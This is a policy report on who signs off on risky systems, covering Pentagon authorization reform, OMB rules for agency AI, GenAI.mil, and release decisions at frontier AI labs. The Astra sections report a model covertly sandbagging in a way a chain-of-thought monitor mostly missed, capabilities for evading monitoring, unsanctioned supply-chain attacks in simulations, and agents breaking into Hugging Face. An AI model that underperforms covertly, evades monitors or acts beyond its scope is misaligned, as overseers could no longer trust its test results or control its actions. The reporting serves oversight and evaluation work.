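In January 2025, the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, proposed a much more radical change. As Carroll describes it, the department would drop its pre-authorization compliance requirements, let vendors compete on performance, and make them pay if something went wrong. New companies could enter the market without spending a year on paperwork, and the threat of liability would give them a reason to care about security.

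Carroll agrees with the board that compliance costs too much for the security it provides, but she objects that money cannot undo some failures. If an enemy uses an unassessed system to steal secrets or disable a weapon, a fine does not recover the secrets or bring back the people who were relying on the weapon. Liability is also weak here because a small company may cause far more damage than it could pay for. The board's approach makes more sense for systems whose failures do little damage and can be reversed.

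Her alternative keeps a test before first use but makes it shorter and public. Officials would publish the critical controls a system must have and list which official covers which kind of system. Once a system had those controls, its team would stop working through the rest as a checklist. AI agents would attack the system repeatedly and without warning for as long as it ran, and the team would repair the most dangerous weaknesses first.

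Publishing the controls is the easiest part to support because it takes little effort, reveals no specific weakness, and lets a company find out what an official wants before signing a contract. It would also make it harder for companies to shop around for a more lenient official, at least on the points the list covers.

The testing is riskier. Carroll offers no trial results, and she warns that staff may trust the AI's findings too readily. Congress would also have to provide the money. Still, the agents only need to do better than the present system, which relies on assessors who visit for a week or two and may not understand the technology. The Army's plan to use frontier models in Project Gatekeeper may provide some early evidence.

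Carroll would then let an authorization from any one military or intelligence official count across all the services, except for a short list of systems such as nuclear command and control. This would remove much of the duplication, but it would also make a lenient official far more valuable to an applicant, because the other services would accept that official's approval too. Carroll says the idea depends heavily on the continuous testing, so the department would be wise to prove that the testing works before adopting automatic reuse.

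She also suggests rules that would automatically remove a system if its team failed to fix known vulnerabilities. Approval would then end by default unless the team did the work, as it did before ongoing authorization dropped the end date. The rules would be harder to apply to a system that troops were using, because their commander would ask for an exception and an official would have to decide whether to grant it.

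## How federal agencies approve their own uses of AI

A federal agency that wants to use an AI model may have to make two decisions. An authorizing official decides whether the computer system is secure enough to run, as with any other system. If the model's output will largely settle something important, such as whether a family gets a benefit, an official must also decide whether that use of the model is acceptable. The White House set the current rules for the second decision in April 2025 and gave agencies a year to comply. For most uses that agencies rated as high-impact, the public inventory does not show whether anyone tested the model first.

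### What a security authorization leaves out

Suppose the agency behind the heating-benefits website buys access to a commercial AI model that reads each application and recommends approval or refusal. The model runs on the vendor's servers. A security assessor would check who can log in, whether applicants' bank details are encrypted on their way to the vendor, what data the vendor keeps, and whether anyone would notice an intruder.

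The system could pass all those checks while the model wrongly rejected one eligible applicant in ten. It might misread the pay records of people whose income changes every month. Staff with a backlog might accept its recommendations without opening the files. Under NIST's framework, the official is supposed to consider harm to individuals, but the assessor tests security and privacy controls, so the authorization package would contain little evidence about wrongful rejections.

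The Department of the Air Force gave a typical answer when users asked whether its in-house chatbot was compliant. Its *NIPRGPT FAQ* cited independent cybersecurity assessments against standards that included NIST's control catalogue and the military's cloud security rules. Those standards help protect what users type into the chatbot, but they don't measure how often its answers are wrong.

The rules for the second decision come from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of OMB that is usually called M-25-21. Its process for accepting the risk of an AI use "is separate from, and does not supersede," the authorization of the system. The memorandum covers whether a decision made with AI is accurate, fair, safe and lawful. Other rules cover the security of the underlying data, so neither approval can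 replace the other.

### Who signs for a high-impact use

M-25-21 reserves its strictest requirements for high-impact AI. AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, health, safety or access to government services. A use can qualify even if a person makes the final decision. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, pre-employment screening and decisions on claims for critical benefits. The heating model would probably fall under the last. Every agency must have a chief AI officer, and an official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why to that officer in writing.

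Before deploying a high-impact use, the agency must test it under realistic conditions. If the vendor won't share the model or its data, staff can query the service and study its answers, or give the vendor test cases and collect the results. The agency must also complete an impact assessment, which covers the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the possible harm to the public, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the person accepting the risk must see the reviewer's comments.

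The last item in the assessment is "risk acceptance, supported by a signature from the individual accepting the risk". The memorandum doesn't give that individual a title. Agencies must let trained and accountable officials accept risk "at the lowest appropriate level", and Vought encourages agencies to choose people who answer for the program's results.

A senior official must sign a system authorization. At the heating agency, a senior executive might therefore sign off on the website, while a claims manager signs off on the model that recommends refusals. The manager knows the claims better and would hear about mistakes sooner, but has less power to delay a project that the agency's leaders want and may not have the budget to fix it.

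After deployment, the agency must monitor the model, train the staff who use it, and give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal when appropriate. These duties don't give applicants a new legal claim, because the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public".

### Waivers, pilots and the duty to stop

The chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular use. The officer must find in writing, after a risk assessment, that meeting the requirement would increase overall risk to safety or rights, or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must publish a summary.

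These terms are stricter than those the Office of Personnel Management set when it extended every expired authorization with one memo. The second ground for a waiver is still broad, since almost any agency could argue that losing a tool its staff rely on would impede its work. The chief AI officer must also promote AI within the agency, and so has a reason to keep projects going.

Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. Where possible, the people affected must be able to opt out. The memorandum sets no maximum length for a pilot, unlike the Army's rules for interim authorizations to test.

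If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". The deadline for existing uses was April 3, 2026. An agency with a noncompliant use could therefore lawfully bring it into compliance, obtain a waiver, stop it, or conclude that it was not high-impact.

### What the inventories show

Most agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. They reported about 3,600 for 2025, nearly 70 percent more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Some of the growth came from better reporting. NASA's total rose from 18 to 425 mainly because the agency began to include research projects.

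Agencies rated 445 of the uses high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of these, including a tool that summarizes clinical data and a voice bot for its call centers, according to GovExec (2026).

The inventory has fields for tests, impact assessments and independent reviews. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* sorted the agencies' answers for the 445 high-impact uses:

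| Requirement | Established | In progress | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 318 |

These 318 cases may not all be violations. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires answers only for fully deployed high-impact uses, and most uses in the whole inventory were still in development or pilots. Some agencies may also have done the work but left the field blank. Nobody outside the agencies can tell whether a use is missing a required test or doesn't need one yet.

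The form has a field for whether a use has an associated authorization to operate, but none for whether anyone signed the risk acceptance or who signed it. It also has no field for waivers, so the combined inventory doesn't show how many chief AI officers granted. Agencies had to post summaries of their waivers on their own websites by April 3, 2026. About 9 percent of the reported uses were retired, but the form has no field for the reason, so it's impossible to know whether the duty to stop contributed.

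Around the April deadline, several agencies revised their inventories. Some added detail, and some removed the high-impact label. Agencies also listed 110 uses that fell into a category presumed to be high-impact but that officials had ruled were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution fellow who studied the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies justified these rulings by arguing that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. She called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said it would be much easier to determine whether AI was part of a decision at all.

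The heating agency could use the same argument. If a claims officer reads the model's recommendation, glances at the file and clicks "refuse", the agency can describe the officer's judgment as the principal basis for the decision. Whether that is true depends on how often officers overrule the model, and the inventory form has no field for that number.

A narrow definition does spare agencies paperwork for minor uses, and some of the 110 rulings may be correct. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* lists a risk-averse culture as one factor that slows adoption. Friedler's test would also cover a tool that only sorts claims by date. But an agency that wants to avoid the requirements currently decides for itself whether they apply.

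The high-impact category was still in force in August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management advised agencies that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside it, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). M-25-21 presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact, so agencies that follow this advice will need to explain convincingly what the AI does and what the hiring manager does.

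### ChatGPT and Grok on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil

Many agencies now offer general-purpose chatbots to their whole staff. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the largest agencies reported giving at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini. The Defense Department, which OMB exempts from the inventory, has the biggest rollout.

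The department opened GenAI.mil, a website for using commercial AI models on unclassified work, in December 2025. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth presented it as a platform for "every member" of the department (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). The site first offered Google's Gemini, and on August 31, 2026 the department added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. By then more than 1.7 million people had used the site (Military Times, *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*, 2026).

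The Department of War announced that ChatGPT Mil, its version of ChatGPT, was accredited at Impact Level 5, which is the highest authorization for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The announcement named two offices that will expand the use of frontier models, but not the official who accepted the risk. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) probably granted the accreditation, because Microsoft (2025) named it as the body that had approved OpenAI's models at the same level on Microsoft's government cloud. The department's AI office (CDAO) tells teams to identify the authorizing official before they deploy anything. This is one of six questions in the risk management section of its self-assessment, *Pathway to AI Readiness*, and the other five are about cybersecurity.

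The best public account of the evidence is Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Engineers began work in February on a version separate from the commercial product. A former defense official who had taken part in such tests called the process "arduous". DISA builds the environment the model runs in, and the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. In June an OpenAI official expected to launch in early July, but the work took almost two months longer. For Gemini, Google Cloud (2025) pointed to the existing authorizations of its commercial cloud.

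This is useful evidence about the safety of the department's data, but it doesn't show how often ChatGPT Mil misstates a regulation or invents a supply figure. At the December launch, the CDAO announced that certification at Impact Level 5 made the tools "secure for operational use", a phrase readers could easily take to cover the quality of the answers too.

Most of the public objections were about Grok. In February six Democratic senators asked Hegseth whether the department had reviewed Grok's antisemitic posts and fake pornographic images before announcing that Grok would join the network. They also asked whether X or any other outside company would have access to what military staff typed (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). In March Elizabeth Warren objected to a reported plan to let Grok into classified systems. Her letter cited a Wall Street Journal report that an NSA review had found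 security concerns particular to Grok (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). According to the same report, the department's head of responsible AI had circulated warnings about Grok and stepped down partly over the neglect of safety. Warren asked whether the department had tested and evaluated Grok at all.

GenAI.mil is for unclassified work, so the classified review that Warren cited may have dealt with a different version or setting. The Impact Level 5 accreditation partly addresses the senators' questions about data, but not their questions about what Grok writes. According to Military Times, the department said it added Grok because having more suppliers would help it avoid depending on one company. That is a sensible reason to want several models, but it is not evidence that Grok is fit for use. It is unclear whether the department replied to the senators.

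The department had also planned to include Anthropic's Claude. It dropped the plan because Anthropic wanted contract terms ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, while the department demanded access for any lawful purpose. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge ruled against that designation in August 2026, Vincent reports, but in September an appeals court upheld a parallel one made under a different law, according to The Next Web. The dispute was over acceptable uses, which an Impact Level 5 accreditation does not settle.

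OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov in background conversations that they did not want the models on GenAI.mil used in combat, but those statements are not binding. The accreditation also would not stop an officer from pasting ten personnel files into a chatbot and asking which candidate to promote, even though promotion decisions are on M-25-21's list of presumed high-impact purposes. The memorandum applies to the Defense Department but exempts AI that is part of a national security system, and the ChatGPT Mil announcement does not mention whether GenAI.mil is one.

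### When the vendor changes the model

An authorization describes a system at a particular time, and a significant change is supposed to reopen the decision. Suppose the heating agency spends two months testing its model on 2,000 old claims and finds that it gets 4 percent wrong. If the vendor releases a new version every six weeks, the version the agency tested may be replaced before anyone signs the authorization. A three-year authorization would cover about 26 versions.

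A new model version might hardly change the system's security. The logins, encryption and servers stay the same, so an authorizing official could reasonably treat the update as routine. Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* lists which services and features are inside the authorization boundary. An agency can use such a list to see where it may send its data, but not to check whether the new version is as accurate as the previous one.

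M-25-21 requires the impact assessment to set out how the agency will reassess a use after a "significant modification", which includes an update that changes the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. But the agency can't know whether an update has done that until it tests the new version. The vendor can describe its changes in general terms but is unlikely to know how they affect heating claims.

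The agency could ask the vendor to keep one version running unchanged. Its test results would remain valid, but its staff would miss later improvements and perhaps security fixes. Ueland has complained that slow acquisition and security processes leave agencies with outdated technology. A better arrangement would be to keep the 2,000 old claims, run every new version on them, and switch only if the results are good enough. This would take little work once the test existed, but the vendor would have to give notice and keep the old version available while the agency tested the new one.

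Vought told agencies to update their security policies by the end of 2025, including those on continuous authorization for AI. FedRAMP 20x is also making security evidence easier to update. That evidence still would not show a rise in wrong refusals, so the heating agency would have to measure those itself and decide in advance how many are too many. M-25-21 requires a plan to stop using a high-impact model that is not performing "at an appropriate level", and lets each agency choose that level.

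## Who signs off on a model release at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

When an AI company releases a model, or replaces the version an agency has tested, someone inside the company has decided that the new one is safe enough. At OpenAI, the company's leadership decides on the recommendation of an internal advisory group. At Google DeepMind, an internal review forum decides, and at Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of its safety policy do. Under their own safety frameworks, none of the three companies needs outside agreement. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published a long and often unflattering account of the evidence, but its description of the decision did not name anyone who accepted the remaining risk.

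### OpenAI: a recommendation, then a decision by leadership

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently" minimize the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In May 2026, the company called this framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

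OpenAI staff test the model and write internal reports on its capabilities and safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the reports and recommends what safeguards a release needs. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. An appendix to the framework defines leadership as the chief executive or a designee, and makes that person responsible for accepting any residual risk. A federal authorizing official has nearly the same job. OpenAI's chief executive also answers for both the risk and the launch date, as Marilyn Tavenner did in 2013.

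The advisory group can't stop a release, but OpenAI (2025) said that the board's Safety and Security Committee, created in May 2024, oversees major releases and may delay one until safety concerns are resolved. The framework doesn't require the committee's approval, however, so a release goes ahead unless the committee intervenes.

When the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure as a public benefit corporation, they required its directors to consider only the company's mission when deciding on safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, regards this as the most important of the 20 concessions the two officials won, because it stops directors from weighing shareholders' financial interests. The rule helps only if safety questions reach the directors in time and with honest information, and OpenAI has had trouble with that before.

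OpenAI publishes a system card with each major model, summarizing the tests and safeguards. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new legal requirements. The framework has sections on "risk acceptance determination" and on who is responsible for managing risk, so OpenAI now uses much the same vocabulary as NIST.

### Anthropic: risk reports in place of a promise to pause

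Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out capability levels and the protections each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic also promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer.

Under the 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. If they chose to deploy, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but they did not need either body's approval. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its directors. Requiring a second signature helps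 only if the second signer is free to refuse, and in October 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may well be true, but a laboratory can make the same argument before every release, and it will sound more persuasive inside the company as the technology gets more dangerous. An employee who wanted to stop a release could once point to a written promise, but now also has to win an argument about competitors. Still, a written rule didn't make OPM switch off its unauthorized systems, and it is hard to know whether Anthropic would have kept its promise once that became expensive.

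The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, 2026 is built around Risk Reports. It sets rules for their timing, contents, redactions and external review, and includes an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors. A Risk Report assesses the danger from the company's models as of a given date, so it is closer to ongoing authorization than to a decision about one release. Anthropic publishes the reports with some passages removed.

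According to Anthropic's change log, an April revision strengthened the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can now request an external review of a Risk Report and must receive regular briefings. The trust can also approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic selects, which is an improvement on FedRAMP, where Microsoft chose its own assessor. But none of these powers lets the trust veto a release, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer probably still decide whether to release a model.

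Anthropic has also begun to check models before its own staff use them. According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, the company set aside 24 hours to look for misaligned behavior before wide internal use of an early version. A day is short, but a check after internal deployment would miss some of the risk, because that is when a model first gets access to a laboratory's own code and computers.

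### Google DeepMind: approval by a forum

Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 17, 2026), when a model reaches a critical capability level, staff develop safeguards and write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The "appropriate corporate governance body" then reviews the case, and Google may make the model generally available only if that body approves.

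According to Google (2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. Applications built on the models go through separate reviews. The framework's February 2025 version named three councils, including one on AGI safety and one on compliance across Google, that might have to approve a response when a model came close to a dangerous capability.

A forum can bring in more expertise than one executive, but it leaves outsiders with no particular person to question afterward, which is why NIST wants a named official. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the latest version, calls the framework's new governance section "thin" and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders. Google's senior executives could presumably overrule the forum, but the framework gives no outside body that power.

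Google DeepMind's written rule on internal use is clearer than its rule on who decides. Since September 2025 it has required a safety case review before large-scale internal deployment of models that reach its advanced levels for automating AI research. It publishes a model card with each release and, for some models, a separate report on the framework's tests.

### GPT-6 Astra: 27 days from warning to release

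On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded from several days of tests that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it was still developing. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. No earlier OpenAI model had received this rating.

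In this situation, the April 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards and security would meet a Critical standard. In practice, OpenAI halted part of the work, pausing internal activities with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. It also encrypted the model's files and monitored every use in which the model could take actions. It had already stopped some frontier training for two weeks after other OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It held back its largest training run for longer and restarted it on August 28.

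Whether that satisfied the rule depends on what counts as specifying a standard. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, that its safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from misusing the model and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. These goals are sensible but have no measurable pass mark, though NIST doesn't set one either.

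OpenAI still deserves credit for the pauses because, unlike OPM, it stopped work that it was paying for and wanted to finish. It could do this partly because no customers relied on Astra yet. FedRAMP gave up that advantage when it let agencies adopt GCC High during the review.

By September 1, OpenAI believed that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model on September 3.

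OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the decision in one sentence. An internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. Under the framework, "leadership" means Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designated. The sentence doesn't mention the board's committee or give the group's recommendation, so a reader can't tell whether leadership followed it or whether any member disagreed. At CMS, Congress had to question the security chief under oath before the public learned that she had recommended refusing authorization.

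OpenAI attached conditions to the release. At first, it let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and it planned to extend that access to verified defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. It gave accounts that looked risky a version that refuses more requests. These conditions did more to limit exposure than the ones Tavenner set for HealthCare.gov.

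### What OpenAI knew about Astra

The evidence for the Critical rating was strong. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in, with no hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack against a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and in another 12 hours it adapted the attack to the official version. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

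Irregular, an outside security firm, found somewhat less capability. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest-style challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI did not use that result to argue for a lower rating and fewer obligations, though it could have.

The safeguards are harder to judge. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for Sol, although OpenAI ran this test without the filters that protect the public version. Four private firms then attacked the model and its safeguards together, and none found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits. The company says it has added mitigations and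 is still testing them.

OpenAI also tested what Astra might do without being asked. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. The company built another test from the hardest problems in the exercise that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, and added a tempting way to cheat by attacking nearby systems. Sol tried this in 56 percent of cases and Astra never did.

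Those results are encouraging only if Astra behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test, and the system card is much less reassuring about that. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor that read only this reasoning caught less than 11 percent of the questions Astra had deliberately missed. The same monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate misses. OpenAI wrote that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

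The researchers had instructed Astra to hide, so the experiment shows ability rather than inclination. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses this and adds that there was no sign of Astra concealing complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. But an ability to fake low scores makes every other test in the card less reliable. This was probably the most important residual risk in the release, because it affects how far anyone can trust the evidence for accepting the other risks.

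The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested this before Astra's release but had too little time. It found that Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems than Sol could without writing any reasoning down, and concluded that Astra had capabilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute did not complete tests in which Astra worked as an agent, and made no claim about whether Astra would evade monitors in practice. The assessors of OPM's main network, who had seven days, were also short of time.

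OpenAI kept revising the system card after the launch. On September 9 it expanded its discussion of the limitations of its alignment tests, and noted that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". On September 29 it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. Under NIST's rules, an authorizing official would have to ask whether an agent that runs all day is a significant change from the model the assessors tested. OpenAI described dots as built on existing capabilities, which suggests it thought the earlier evidence still largely applied.

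### What the AI Security Institute found after release

On September 28, less than four weeks after the launch, the AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack corrupts software that other people will later install. OpenAI had said publicly that Astra was better at staying within its authorized scope. Both findings can be correct, since they come from different tests, but OpenAI's leadership would have wanted evidence like the institute's before deciding whether to release the model.

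*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published on December 1, describes the institute's larger test, in which three models attacked its hardest simulated company network. Security specialists had reviewed the network's design, and nobody had planted a way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first model to get through a small, weakly defended network.

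Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, at a median cost of $168. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The models had some help, because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

The institute concluded that the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) makes clear in its abstract that the testers had switched off the cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show whether the release was wise. It does show how much now depends on those safeguards, because anyone who found a reliable way around them would have a tool that can cheaply break into a well-designed network.

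### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The closest thing to an independent assessor's report on a frontier laboratory is *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026 by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. The review examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend.

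METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. It thought this was mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such damage, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

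Anthropic reached a conclusion that METR shares, but METR considers Anthropic's evidence too weak to prove it. An authorizing official could reasonably accept that for a system that won't change. But it provides very little assurance about the next version of an AI model, because models lose the protection of limited capability as they improve.

In November, METR used Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review that month, METR wrote that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated this acceleration.

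Five days after the assessment, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had reached its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR, an outside reviewer, had already raised the question publicly, though the timing doesn't prove that it changed the company's mind.

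METR saw material that the public couldn't, disagreed with Anthropic in print, and explained what the disagreement was about, all of which FedRAMP's assessors apparently found difficult. Readers still have to trust METR on some points, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in November, saying it could help others speed up their development. The main weakness is that METR published its verdict on the July risk in October, when the models concerned had been in use for months, and no release depended on it.

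### The joint safety board that Microsoft and OpenAI skipped

A company can release a model without its review body's approval. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, previously had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval, before OpenAI had announced the model.

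In 2024, Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in Bing without the safety board's prior review. His article, *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance*, based this on the account of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model and that the safety board hadn't reviewed the tests beforehand, though it said the board approved them later.

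OpenAI's directors were slow to learn of the missing approval. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, writes in *The Optimist* (2025) that an employee mentioned it to one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Altman hadn't raised it in the meeting. Around the same time, by Hagey's account, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. In 2023 Altman reportedly told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need the board's review. When Murati checked, the top lawyer said he hadn't told Altman that.

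Much of this account comes from people who opposed Altman when the board briefly removed him in November 2023, and the stories about what he said are harder to confirm than the India test, which Microsoft admitted. The episode about the three additions also concerns what Altman told the directors, and doesn't by itself prove that the other two reached users without approval.

In the admitted case, people could switch the model on without showing the board's approval, so those in a hurry could get it afterward. Federal agencies can also skip a signature, but their inspectors general count the missing ones. OpenAI's directors depended on Toner thinking to ask for the documents.

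### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026, about a month after the Astra launch. He called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

The August pauses support OpenAI's answer, at least for Astra. But the person in charge of writing up the evidence is unusually well placed to see how a company treats it, and "broken" is a strong word from someone in that job. Outsiders have no good way to settle the disagreement because OpenAI publishes only its own summary, not the Safeguards Report or the advisory group's recommendation. OPM's auditors, by contrast, could check the authorization packages themselves.

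## The 2026 executive order and federal review before release

Under Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026, AI companies can volunteer to let the government test their most capable models before release. Federal staff get up to 30 days to study a model that the government thinks is unusually good at hacking. The order does not assign any official to approve the release, refuse it or accept the risk. On September 29, six companies signed a White House agreement promising internal controls and independent audits. There is no penalty for breaking the agreement.

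### What the order sets up

The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. Much of the order concerns defense, such as hardening federal networks and setting up a clearinghouse to coordinate fixes for software flaws. The short part on frontier models gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

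The benchmark measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". After consulting CISA and White House advisers, the NSA's director determines whether a model reaches the threshold for a "covered frontier model".

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners, which would use the model early to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does.

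A developer may learn little about how the government judged its model, because officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, points out that the order neither defines advanced cyber capabilities nor sets a deadline for the government to answer. A company that disagreed with a designation would have trouble challenging it without seeing the standard. It is reasonable to keep the test questions secret, since a developer that knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold, but that doesn't explain the lack of a deadline.

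The benchmark also covers only one kind of danger. It does not measure help with biological weapons or GPT-6 Astra's ability to fail a test on purpose without a monitor noticing.

The order rules out using this section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Just Security, Trump would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to impose such a requirement lawfully, and the order doesn't rely on an existing statute.

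OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already voluntarily submitted models for testing to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. But the order gave an intelligence agency, the NSA, the power to designate models. In June, the White House also issued a directive restricting CAISI, which Gizmodo described as defanging the unit. CAISI had shared some information about models' capabilities with the public, which the NSA is much less likely to do.

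### The draft withdrawn in May

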